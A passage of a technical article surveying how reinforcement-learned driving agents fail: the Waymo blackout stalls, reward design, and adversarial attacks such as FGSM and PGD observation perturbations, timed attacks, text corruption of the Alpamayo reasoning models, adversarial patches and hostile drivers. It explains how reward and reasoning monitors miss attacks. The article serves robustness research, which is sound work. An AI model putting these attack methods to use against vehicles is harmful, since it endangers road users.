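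In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The regulator defines these as stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, although Waymo notes that the number also includes waits in ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

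At a hearing in March 2026, city officials reported that at least three of the stopped Waymo cars had obstructed emergency services, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. (The summary's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis counts stops rather than cars.) In January, Waymo had told the regulator that its cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", as reported in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Both statements may be accurate, but a collision count would include none of these cases.

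The blackout also exposed a weakness that tests with a single car can't reveal. One car waiting for confirmation causes little trouble, but hundreds requesting it at once can overload the people who respond. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have to free them in a particular order. An adversary who could confuse many cars at once might cause the same kind of jam.

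Waymo's cars stalled again on 4 July 2026, on a smaller scale. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a letter from San Francisco's mayor saying that the cars had become "immobilized in travel lanes" by the end of the fireworks. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some had run out of charge, which has nothing to do with how well a policy handles disturbances. None of these events is a clean test of a reinforcement-learned policy, because Waymo's cars combine learned models with separate checks and remote assistance. In the blackout, the long waits came from the confirmation procedure.

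### When is stopping the right response?

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. The standard uses the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The car may stop in its lane or first move out of traffic, depending on what has failed and where. "Minimal" means the lowest risk possible in the circumstances, which can still be high.

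Sometimes a car clearly should have stopped sooner. On 6 November 2026, police officers near San Francisco were holding back freeway traffic so that others could clear debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars until the officers closed it. Barmann recalls that Waymo's cars had driven into deeply flooded streets in San Antonio earlier that year. An agent that has learned never to lose time would make more mistakes like these.

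But a sudden stop can cause a collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, the second 15 metres behind the first. A false reading makes the first car brake at the left-turn agent's limit of 7.6 m/s², and it stops after about 15 metres. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, covering 22.5 metres. Even if this driver then brakes just as hard, the second car hits the first at nearly 11 m/s, or about 38 km/h. In a simulator whose drivers always keep a safe distance, this crash would never occur, so the needless stop would look harmless.

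A stationary car can also endanger the people inside. In January 2026, a man punched at the windows of a Waymo in San Francisco for six minutes while three passengers sat in it. The car's software prevents it from moving if a person is too close (SFist, 2026, summarising a New York Times report). In May, another passenger spent about ten minutes in an immobilised car while two vandals shattered the windshield, according to Barmann. The rule protects pedestrians, since a car that drove off whenever someone seemed threatening would eventually injure an innocent person, but it also lets anyone hold the car in place by standing in front of it.

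Whether a stop is safe depends on where the car is, who is behind it, who needs to get past and how long it will stay. A car that has pulled over on a quiet street can wait there for help, but one that has stopped in the middle of a junction should usually move out of the junction first, if it can do so safely.

### Should safety come strictly first?

One could object that crashes shouldn't be weighed against delays. A crash can kill someone, while most delays only waste time, so a car in doubt should wait. Waymo defended its cars' behaviour in the blackout similarly, telling the regulator that the cars handle uncertainty cautiously to avoid entering a junction when they shouldn't.

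The reach-avoid objective treats a collision and a failure to arrive as equally bad. Suppose an agent gets ten chances to turn left before time runs out. At each chance, there is a 20% probability of a wide gap, which is safe to take. Otherwise the gap is narrow, and taking it carries a 30% risk of a crash. A policy that takes only wide gaps never crashes and arrives in 89.3% of runs. A second policy takes only wide gaps for the first nine chances but takes any gap at the tenth. It arrives in 96.8% of runs and crashes in the other 3.2%. The reach-avoid objective ranks the second policy higher, although most people would rather ride with the first.

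Giving safety strict priority would select the patient policy here, but only because some gaps in the example carry no risk. If taking even a wide gap carried a one-in-a-million risk of collision, the policy with the fewest collisions would be never to turn, and arrival would not affect the choice. Every manoeuvre in real traffic carries some risk, so a car that followed this rule literally would stay parked.

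It is more workable for the designer to set a limit on collision probability and maximise arrivals within it. Reinforcement learning can handle priorities ordered this way. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy must first achieve a required reach-avoid probability and only then minimise a separate cost. From states where no policy can achieve the required probability, the method prioritises raising it. Because the reach-avoid probability covers arrival as well as safety, the method would still need a separate limit on collisions to satisfy the objection.

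The objection also depends on what counts as harm. If the failure set contains only collisions, a car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes has not failed. If the set also includes blocking an emergency vehicle or stopping on a railway crossing, even someone who puts safety strictly first has reason to want the car to move.

### Rewarding progress without rewarding a parked car

Designers also have to express both demands in the reward. Many driving rewards add up separate terms for speed, position, orientation and comfort, and such a sum can reward a car for standing still. If an agent gets 0.2 points per step for staying in the centre of its lane and another 0.2 for a smooth ride, a car parked there gets 12 points in 30 steps.

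Jaeger and colleagues avoid this in *CaRL* (2025), where the only source of reward is route completion, the share of the planned route that the car has covered. A collision or another major infraction ends the episode, so the car earns nothing more. A lesser infraction, such as speeding, reduces the reward for as long as it lasts. In simplified form, the reward at each step is

r = (progress along the route) × m

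where m is 1 during correct driving and smaller during an infraction. If a full route is worth 100 points and speeding halves the reward, a car that speeds for a quarter of the route earns 87.5. A car that never moves earns nothing, however smoothly it stands there.

Earlier attempts with simple rewards had worked only on roads without other traffic. Jaeger and colleagues found that success depended on the mini-batch size, the amount of experience used in each update of the network. When they raised it from 256 to 1,024 samples, learning improved drastically in their simulations, and the simple reward outperformed an established complex one.

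A reward like this discourages freezing, but it doesn't treat a crash as worse than a permanent stop. Suppose a car has covered 40% of its route and can either stop for good or take a manoeuvre that ends in a crash with probability q and otherwise lets it finish. Stopping earns nothing more, while going on earns another 60 points with probability 1 − q. If the end of the episode is the only penalty for a crash, going on is better at any risk below certainty. A designer who wants more caution can subtract an extra penalty C for a crash. Going on then pays only if

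q < 60 / (60 + C)

With C at 540 points, the car accepts a risk of up to 10%, and with C at 5,940 it accepts up to 1%. A larger penalty prevents reckless turns but makes the car easier to stall. At the 1% setting, an adversary only has to make a true risk of 0.5% look like 2% to keep the car where it is. Training against an adversary can make the car similarly overcautious if the policy learns to treat usually harmless readings as dangerous.

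## How do false observations mislead a driving agent?

An adversary who wants a 0.5% risk to look like 2% has to find false readings that have this effect on the particular policy under attack. Researchers have developed several ways to calculate such readings, and most make the same assumptions about what the adversary can change.

### The real situation stays the same

Researchers usually model a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. In a state s the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability p(s′ | s, a) that depends only on s and a. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds an adversary that shows the agent a false state ŝ instead of s, and calls the result a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. The adversary chooses ŝ from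 a permitted set B(s), which in the paper's experiments contains every state whose values all lie within ε of the true ones.

For a fixed policy π, the expected return under the strongest such adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Like any false observation, ŝ affects only which action the policy chooses. The next state and the reward depend on that action and the true state s. The V(s′) on the right is also a worst-case value, so the strongest adversary accounts for what it can do at later steps.

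Zhang and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the true worst case. That works for a small number of states, but the left turn has 26 continuous inputs, so practical attacks have to approximate the worst case.

Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder than finding the best attack. In a three-state example from the paper, the policy that does best without an attack gets no reward once the adversary misreports the states, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and still gets some. Sometimes no policy is best from every starting state, because improving the result from one state worsens it from another.

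The paper also shows that an attack can reduce the return by at most a constant times the largest change the adversary can cause in the policy's action probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, the constant is about 19,800. A 30-step left turn has only about 27 points of return to lose, so this limit is informative only if no false observation shifts the action probabilities by more than about 0.14%. The limit supports the idea that a steadier policy is harder to attack, but it guarantees very little for an actual left turn.

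### Calculating the false reading

In a targeted attack, the adversary first picks a target action a*, which is the action it wants the agent to take. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the action with the lowest Q-value. The adversary then measures how far the policy is from that action:

L(o′) = ‖π(o′) − a*‖²

The gradient of L shows, for each input, whether raising it would bring the policy closer to the target or take it further away. The adversary moves every input a small distance η in the helpful direction, pulls back any value that has gone further than ε from the truth, and repeats:

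o′ ← clip( o′ − η · sign(∇L(o′)), o − ε, o + ε )

Researchers call the repeated version projected gradient descent (PGD). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε instead.

A made-up policy with two inputs is simple enough to attack by hand. Let x be the gap to an oncoming car as a fraction of 200 m, and y its speed as a fraction of 15 m/s. The policy is

π(x, y) = 10x − 5y + 1.5

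and its output is a fraction of the maximum acceleration, 7.6 m/s², with negative values for braking. The car is really 20 m away and travelling at 9 m/s, so x = 0.10, y = 0.60 and the output is −0.5. The agent brakes at 3.8 m/s², which is sensible, since the other car will arrive in 2.2 seconds and the agent needs 3 to get across.

The adversary wants full acceleration, so a* = 1. The gradient of L is 2 × (−0.5 − 1) × 10 = −30 for the gap and 2 × (−0.5 − 1) × (−5) = +15 for the speed. Only the signs matter, and they tell the adversary to raise the gap and lower the speed. With ε = 0.05 and steps of 0.02, the attack goes like this:

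| | Gap input | Speed input | Policy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reading | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| After step 1 | 0.12 | 0.58 | −0.20 |
| After step 2 | 0.14 | 0.56 | +0.10 |
| After step 3 | 0.15 | 0.55 | +0.25 |

The third step would have moved the inputs to 0.16 and 0.54, but the bound limits them to 0.15 and 0.55. The agent therefore receives a gap of 30 m and a speed of 8.25 m/s, or 3.6 seconds. It accelerates at 1.9 m/s² when the actual gap is 2.2 seconds. This acceleration is lower than the adversary aimed for, but it is enough for the attack.

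For a linear policy, the largest possible shift in the action is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. With 26 inputs and an average absolute weight of 5, the largest shift would be 6.5, although full braking and full acceleration are only 2 apart. A linear policy also has the same gradient signs everywhere, so one FGSM step would have found the same false reading. In a neural network, the signs can change as the input changes, so repeated small steps often work better.

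### Weak attacks can make a policy look robust

An adversary can also search directly for the false observation that leads the agent to the action with the lowest Q-value, without choosing a target action first. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier version of this attack mistakenly calculated the Q-value as if the false observation were true. The adversary has to calculate it for the real situation, because that is where the car will carry out the action.

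PPO poses a related problem because its critic estimates the value of states but not of individual actions. An attacker who relies on this critic searches for a false observation that would indicate a bad state if it were true. In traffic, the observation could show a car right in front of the agent, and the agent would probably just brake.

Zhang and colleagues therefore designed two attacks that don't use the agent's critic. The maximal action difference attack picks the false observation that most changes the policy's action distribution. The robust Sarsa attack trains a new critic on the finished policy's behavior and uses that critic to find harmful actions.

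In tests on simulated robots, a PPO policy for Walker2d, a two-legged walker, earned an average of 4,620 points without an attack. At ε = 0.05, it still earned 4,590 under the attack that used PPO's own critic and 4,469 under the maximal action difference attack, but only 914 under the robust Sarsa attack. The policy would have looked robust to anyone who had tried only the first two attacks.

### A few well-timed attacks

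The action that differs most from the right one isn't necessarily the most harmful, because harm also depends on timing. Suppose a car approaches the oncoming lane at 8 m/s, and false readings make it brake fully and stop in 4.2 m. If the braking starts 10 m before the lane, the car stops well short of it. The same change in acceleration as the car enters the lane would leave it stopped in the path of oncoming traffic.

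An adversary that considers only the current step can't plan for later ones. One way to train an adversary to plan ahead is to use reinforcement learning, with the fixed policy as part of the adversary's environment. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training the adversary this way and training the policy against it.

Other researchers first tried simpler rules for when to attack. Schott and colleagues describe one method that attacks only when the critic's estimate is above a threshold, and another that predicts future states and compares the damage from different attack plans. A third rule, by Lin and colleagues, attacks only when the policy strongly prefers one action over the others, a sign that the choice matters. Rules like these need thresholds or models designed for each task.

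In an earlier left-turn study, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, left the timing to a learned adversary. At each step it decides whether to attack and which action to aim for, and then FGSM or PGD calculates the false reading. It earns a reward only for a collision, and the number of attacks per run may not exceed a budget Γ:

o′ₜ = oₜ + xₜδₜ, with |δₜ| ≤ ε, xₜ = 0 or 1, and Σ xₜ ≤ Γ

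The adversary observes the traffic, the action the agent is about to take, and the number of attacks it has left. It needs that number to decide whether to attack now or save its last attack for a better moment.

The table gives collision rates over 100 runs for each policy, with the average number of attacks per run in brackets. All the attacks in it use FGSM. PPO, SAC and TD3 are ordinary policies, and FNI is the safety-oriented one described earlier.

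| Policy | No attack | Every step, random target | Every step, learned target | Learned target and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 46% (25.8) | 98% (17.4) | 96% (2.5) |
| SAC | 0% | 47% (24.6) | 94% (20.1) | 88% (2.7) |
| TD3 | 20% | 76% (22.2) | 100% (17.4) | 94% (2.0) |
| FNI | 2% | 49% (23.9) | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) |

Two or three well-timed false readings caused almost as many collisions as false readings at every step. Attacks with random targets did much less damage, even at more than 20 per run. The adversary used about three attacks against FNI whether its budget was 5 or 10. Traffic density made a bigger difference, as the collision rate for FNI was 64% with fewer cars on the road and 96% in dense traffic.

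The paper also reports that well-timed attacks are at least 130% more efficient than constant ones. It measures efficiency by multiplying the collision rate by e^(−0.05N), where N is the number of attacks, so the figure depends on how heavily the formula penalises each attack. N is also hard to compare, because an adversary that attacks at every step keeps going until the crash, and its 17 attacks largely reflect the number of steps before the collision.

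Fan and colleagues call their adversary black-box, but it uses FGSM and PGD, which both need the policy's gradient. Under the same timing rules, an adversary that replaced the agent's action caused collisions in 94% to 100% of runs, only slightly more than the false readings did. The small difference could mean that the policies are very easy to manipulate, or that ε, the limit on how much the readings can be changed, was large. The paper doesn't state its value. The researchers expect rare attacks to be harder to detect, which is plausible, but they didn't test a detector.

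*Sharpening the Spear* (2025) trains such adversaries faster by reusing knowledge from earlier attack tasks. Wei and colleagues defend their left-turn agent by training it against a sparse adversary.

### Why falling reward is a poor alarm

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, found that monitoring an agent's reward for sudden drops can fail badly as a way to detect attacks. They studied safe reinforcement learning, in which a policy earns as much reward as it can while keeping its expected safety cost below a limit.

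If a policy earns the most reward possible within a safety limit, any behaviour that earns more must break that limit. An adversary can therefore cause harm by helping the agent earn more reward. For example, if a car is rewarded for speed but has to obey a speed limit, an adversary only has to make the speedometer read too low for the car to exceed the limit.

Liu and colleagues tested this attack on three simulated robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") in tasks without road traffic. In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for moving fast but must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle larger than the safe area. The perturbation bound was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the others, and each figure averages 50 runs of each of five trained policies.

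| Task | Reward without attack | Reward under attack | Cost without attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 359 | 0.0 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |

In the first four tasks, an alarm for falling reward would not have gone off while the robots broke their safety limits. It would have gone off in the last two, where the attack was meant to raise the reward but lowered it. The attack uses the critic's estimates one step at a time, so it doesn't always find a false observation that raises the reward over the whole run.

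The maximal action difference attack, by contrast, lowered the reward but did little to raise the safety cost, possibly because robots that collect less reward also stay away from risky places. In Car-Circle it caused even fewer violations than random noise. A safety test that used only this attack would have missed most of the danger.

The left turn has no separate safety cost, but the 2024 results show a similar pattern. Under the well-timed attack, FNI's total reward fell from 26.1 to 14.5 because crashes cut the runs short. Its mean speed, which determines the reward at each step before a crash, rose from 12.7 to 13.4 m/s. An alarm based on per-step reward would therefore have indicated slightly better driving than usual until the collision. An alarm based on observations could also miss some attacks, since the illusory attacks described earlier keep the observations statistically normal.

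### Attacks without access to the network

An adversary who can't see a policy's weights can still estimate the gradient by trying out inputs. It raises one input by a small amount μ, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

∂L/∂oᵢ ≈ [ L(o + μeᵢ) − L(o − μeᵢ) ] / 2μ

Here eᵢ means that only input i changes. In the two-input example, increasing the gap by 0.01 gives L = 1.96, and decreasing it by 0.01 gives L = 2.56. The difference of −0.60, divided by 0.02, is −30, the same gradient as before.

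This takes two queries per input, or 52 for the 26 numbers in the left turn. An image of 84 by 84 pixels would need 14,112 queries per step. Pan and colleagues reduce the number by first testing a random sample of pixels and then only the neighbours of those that matter. They assume an adversary who can query a copy of the agent, for instance because a company ships the software to its customers.

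*Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms* (Zhang, Azad and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of attack to simulated highway driving. The paper described its attack as the first of its kind against reinforcement learning, although Pan and colleagues had published theirs a year earlier. One of the two agents chose between five manoeuvres, and the adversary tried to make it accelerate constantly so that it would never change lanes. The other agent controlled steering and acceleration directly, and the adversary tried to make it turn right at full throttle. Most of the successful false readings took fewer than 50 rounds of adjustment per driving step.

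The attack cut the first agent's average reward from 311 to 108 and the second's from 233 to 45. The study doesn't report how often the cars crashed, so part of the drop could come from slower driving or from leaving the right-hand lane, where agents earned a small bonus. The researchers tuned the attack to keep changes within 0.2, which they describe as a 10% deviation, but this could still be a large error. They scaled positions from a range of −100 to 100 m, so if the scaled values run from −1 to 1, a change of 0.2 is an error of 20 m.

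### Attacks on the steering signal

A false observation has to pass through the rest of the driving system before it can affect how the car moves. In Wong and colleagues' tests of printed patches, for example, GPS-based rules sometimes overrode the steering that a patch had caused. An adversary who changes the command on its way to the wheels avoids such checks.

Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, tested this in CARLA, in closed loop. The agent had to overtake six slower cars on a freeway, and the adversary tried to push it sideways into one of them. The steering command at each step is a mix of the previous command and the agent's new adjustment u:

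commandₜ = 0.9 × commandₜ₋₁ + 0.1 × (uₜ + δₜ), with |δₜ| ≤ ε

The value u lies between −1 and 1. At ε = 1, the adversary can move the steering by at most a tenth of its one-sided range in one 0.1-second step. If the agent didn't respond, the shift would grow to 65% of that range within a second. An agent that countersteered fully could cancel the shift, so the attack works best when another car is too close for the agent to correct in time.

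The adversary was itself a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It could practise against the agent in the simulator but had no access to the agent's network. One version used a camera to observe the road. Another had only a motion sensor, which is easier to hide in a car, and learned by imitating the camera version.

The camera version of the attack at ε = 1 cut an image-based reinforcement learning agent's average driving reward from 346 to 55 over 30 runs. The motion-sensor version did slightly worse. Most of the damage occurred between ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.75, so the agent could correct only small disturbances.

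Wu and colleagues also tested CARLA's built-in autopilot, which plans a path and follows it with a conventional feedback controller. Under this kind of attack, the autopilot performed better than the learned agent when disturbances were small, but worse when they were strong.

### Driving models that reason in words

Some recent driving models take text as well as camera images and write a short explanation before they plan a path. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked two of these models, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. Both models learned to reproduce example outputs, a method called supervised learning, and Alpamayo 1.5 then underwent reinforcement learning.

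The attack corrupted only the text, not the camera images, by changing capital letters, scrambling words and adding wrong characters. A person could still read the result. Such errors can also occur without an adversary, for instance when a car's speech recognition transcribes a spoken instruction incorrectly.

In the closed-loop test, the models drove through 50 simulated scenes, and each call to the model received one randomly corrupted text, with no search for especially harmful errors. By the researchers' measure, the attack changed the driven path in 72% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. It changed the content of the written reasoning in 48% to 62% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 40% to 44% for Alpamayo 1.5, depending on which part of the reasoning they examined. The paper's highest figure, 89%, comes from an open-loop test in which the adversary could try up to 100 corrupted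 texts per scene and needed only one to work.

In these rates, an attack on the path counts as a success if, for several steps in a row, the car was further from the recorded human route than in a run with clean text. Two clean runs can differ by chance, so some successes may not be due to the attack. The rates don't count crashes, but Alpamayo 1 had about three or four more collisions under successful attacks than in the matching clean runs. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, which makes its results harder to interpret.

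Changes in the written reasoning had little to do with changes in the car's path. Either could change while the other stayed much the same, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would miss some dangerous cases. Both models mostly ignored harmful instructions in correctly spelled text, so the spelling errors did more damage than the meaning. A simple program that corrected the text before the model received it cut the success rate of attacks on the reasoning from 84% to 43% in the open-loop test, but it wasn't tested against an attacker who knew about the correction.

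Reinforcement learning may not explain the lower success rates against Alpamayo 1.5, because the two models also differ in other ways. The newer one also accepts navigation commands, and corrupting those worked about as well. Teymoorianfard and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes attacks less likely to succeed but more dangerous when they do. In their open-loop test, successful attacks on Alpamayo 1.5's path raised its collision rate from 0% to 10.7%. But the attacks succeeded in only about 22 of 195 scenes, so the increase amounts to roughly two collisions.

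## How can visible objects and other road users make it fail?

An attacker who can't access a driverless car's data can still put up a poster that gives the agent a false observation, or create a real hazard by swerving a second car into the agent's lane.

A poster gives the adversary less control than attacks on input data do. The adversary can't recalculate the pattern at every step, so a single pattern has to work during the car's whole approach, while it grows and changes shape in the camera image.

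### A pattern beside the track

In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021), Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues were among the first to use a fixed object to lead a reinforcement-learned policy to a place the adversary had chosen. Earlier attacks with billboards and road markings had only pushed a policy away from its normal actions, without controlling where the car went. They tested their attack in CarRacing, a simple game that shows one car on a track from above.

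The adversary picks a target image, for example one with the car off the track, and looks for a grey pattern Δ that solves

minimise Σₜ ‖oₜ − o_target‖², subject to ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here oₜ is the view at step t, and the sum covers 25 steps. A pattern that turns the wheel slightly at step 3 also changes the view at step 4, so the adversary first trains a network to predict the next view from the current view and action. With this network and the policy's weights, the adversary can follow the gradient from the target image back through the predicted steps to the pattern.

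On three short stretches of track, the optimised patterns cut the reward over the 25 steps by 18%, 32% and 32%. Random patterns in the same places cut it by 0%, 0% and 11%. The attack's results didn't exactly match its target images, though. On the straight, the car ended up partly off the track instead of completely off it.

The pattern also had to be bold. On the straight, the mean squared change in the policy's actions was 0.126 when ε was 0.9 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.064 when ε was 0.1, no more than a random pattern caused.

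### Posters that stop a car

Wong and colleagues moved this kind of attack to city streets in CARLA. They attacked three agents submitted to the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, without changing the agents' code or settings. NEAT and TCP learned by imitation, although TCP imitated a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Rails comes closest to reinforcement learning because its developers calculated Q-values from recorded drives and trained the network on them.

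The adversary knows the weights of the network that processes the camera images, but nothing about the rest of the agent. To make a patch, it drives the agent past the chosen spot several times and records the camera images. It then pastes a candidate patch into every image at the right size and angle, and adjusts the patch's colours to lower the average loss. For an agent that outputs a brake command b between 0 and 1, the loss in a stopping attack is 1 − b. NEAT outputs waypoints, which are positions the car should drive through, so the adversary pulls them all towards the car's current position.

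On a straight road, all three agents stopped and failed to finish the route. Each had its own patch, so the method carried over between agents, but the study doesn't report a percentage success rate or whether one patch would stop all three. The result comes from one location, and when the researchers repeated the test on TCP, they got three identical results. A patch of random noise did not stop TCP, and neither did a patch optimised without corrections for colour and lighting.

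The researchers tested these patches only in the simulator, and they turned off its lighting effects on the patches because simulated daylight washed out the colours. Real daylight would have a similar effect on a printed poster.

Steering was much harder to manipulate. These attacks used two larger patches instead of one. On the straight road, the patches were meant to send the car left into oncoming traffic, and at a right turn they were meant to make it carry on ahead. They shifted the direction of the waypoints that TCP and NEAT predicted, but both cars kept driving normally.

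Both agents have a rule that steers the car towards the next GPS point on the route if the waypoints lead in too different a direction. When the researchers disabled this rule in TCP, the patches did push the car out of its lane. Disabling it in NEAT wasn't enough, probably because the PID controller, which uses feedback to turn waypoints into steering commands, can smooth out a brief error. According to Wong and colleagues, the GPS rule alone makes a steering attack on TCP impossible at 30% or more of the locations on that map. They report no steering result for Rails, which has no GPS input.

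The rule protects the direction of travel but not the speed, so a car that stands still in the right lane doesn't violate it. It also relies on the GPS signal, which the adversary in this study could not change. An adversary who could also falsify the GPS position might use the rule to steer the car off course.

### Stripes and the distance to the car ahead

Patterns can also deceive a system that works out distances before any driving policy is involved. A stereo camera compares two images taken side by side. The closer an object is, the further its position differs between them:

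distance = fB / d

If two cameras are 0.5 m apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 20 m away shifts by 25 pixels between the left and right images. If the car has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a stripe in the left image also matches its neighbours in the right one, at shifts of 20 and 30 pixels. These shifts correspond to distances of 25 m and 16.7 m, and it's impossible to tell from the stripes alone which match is correct.

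*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a University of Florida announcement, reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The researchers projected a pattern like a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A striped fence could have the same effect without any adversary. The team also developed defences, including a software change that recognises repeated patterns and avoids choosing the wrong match. The announcement gives no error sizes or success rates, so it doesn't show how often a pattern would work in traffic.

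Other research suggests that not every striped poster fools a depth model. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed a patch with a simple repeated texture 7 m away, and the model estimated its distance as 7.1 m. The attack worked only when they left regular gaps between the repeated parts. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) instead covers a whole object with a camouflage texture that blends it into the background from many angles. In a complete driving system, this led to missed obstacles and badly planned paths.

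If the left-turn agent's distances came from a stereo camera, an outsider could change them with paint or a projector, but only in discrete steps. In the example above, the adversary could make 20 m look like 25 m, but not like 22 m.

### Why the simplest adversarial driver learns to ram

An adversary can cause failures by driving a second car, without falsifying the tested car's observations. Researchers usually train this adversary by reinforcement learning against a fixed driving policy, much as they train adversaries that do falsify observations. It needs to observe the traffic but doesn't need access to the tested car's network.

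The obvious reward for an adversary is one point for a collision. This gives it no reason to look for mistakes in the tested car's driving, because it can just drive into the car. Suppose the two cars, each 4.5 m long, travel side by side with 1 m between them and a barrier on the tested car's other side. If the adversary moves sideways at 2 m/s, they touch after half a second. If the tested car brakes at 7.6 m/s², it falls back by less than a metre in that time. No policy could have avoided the crash, so the crash is not evidence of how good the tested policy is.

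*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) compared two rewards for an adversary at a T-junction in CARLA. Two tested cars, both trained with PPO on camera images, had to drive straight across while the adversary turned left. Both versions of the adversary were rewarded for progress and speed. One earned most of its reward for collisions, while the other was rewarded for leaving the road or its lane but not for collisions.

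The second adversary was more disruptive. The tested cars first collided after about 14 seconds, compared with 60 and 28 seconds with the adversary that sought collisions. They also hit each other and spent over 90% of the time outside their lanes. Sharif and Marijan attribute this to the strange scenes an erratic car creates for agents that drive by camera. But the tested cars were already weak, and one of them was outside its lane 28% of the time even without an adversary. The paper's collision rates are harder to compare because they measure the share of each run that counted as a collision, and runs with the first adversary tended to end early.

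### Who is to blame for the crash?

A researcher can also reward the adversary only for crashes that are the tested car's fault. *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) did this on a simulated three-lane highway. The tested car had learned by reinforcement learning to choose speeds and lane changes, and a rule-based check could replace an unsafe choice.

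A simplified version of *responsibility-sensitive safety*, a mathematical model of a driver's duty of care, determines who is to blame. A driver is at fault for hitting the car in front or changing lanes into an occupied space. The adversary earns 1 point if the tested car is clearly at fault and did not try to avoid the crash by braking hard or abandoning the lane change. It earns 0.5 if the tested car did try, and loses up to 1 point if another car is to blame. It also loses a small amount for every step, so quicker crashes score higher. The adversary may cause a crash between the tested car and a third vehicle.

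The table counts the crashes that the rules blame on the tested car, in a million runs of up to 200 seconds each.

| Cars on the road | No adversary | One adversary | Of these, both cars changing lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 1,172 | 513 |
| 15 | 69 | 755 | 286 |
| 20 | 45 | 677 | 274 |

One adversary made these crashes 11 to 23 times as frequent, but they still occurred in only about 0.1% of runs. The table excludes several hundred other crashes per million runs in which the other driver was at fault under the paper's definitions.

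The last column covers crashes in which the tested car was moving from the left lane to the middle while another car moved there from the right. The drivers share the blame, but Zhang and colleagues assign most of it to the one coming from the left, following Chinese traffic law. Under a different rule, nearly half of the crashes in the first row might not count. The others would still outnumber the crashes without an adversary by about 13 to 1.

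The tested car's reward, which penalized all collisions equally, whoever was at fault, may explain part of the increase. In one run, the car could either brake and get hit from behind or drive into the car ahead, and it drove into the car ahead. Under the rules, it was at fault for that crash, but some crash may have been unavoidable by then.

### Could the car have avoided it?

A car can be judged at fault for a collision it could not have avoided. Suppose the tested car is travelling at 15 m/s when another car moves into its lane 5 m ahead at 10 m/s. If the other car holds its speed and the tested car immediately brakes at 7.6 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 1.6 m before their speeds match. But if the other car brakes to a halt just as hard, the tested car would need a gap of 8.2 m to avoid hitting it from behind. The collision would count as the tested car's fault under a rule based only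 on the last moment.

FREA, a scenario generator that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, limits the adversary according to whether the tested car could avoid a crash, rather than who would be to blame. It uses previously collected driving data to estimate the car's largest feasible region, the set of situations from which the car could still stay safe. It then trains the adversary to create danger without forcing the car out of that region. In the example, the adversary could cut in and hold its speed, but not cut in and brake. This limit should produce more near misses and fewer unavoidable crashes. But it depends on the accuracy of the estimate, and data from ordinary driving contain few situations close to a crash.

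### Altering recorded traffic

An adversary trained by reinforcement learning may work only in the kind of traffic it trained in. Other researchers instead start from recordings of real streets and change what one road user does. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a method of this type, similar to the earlier CAT (2023).

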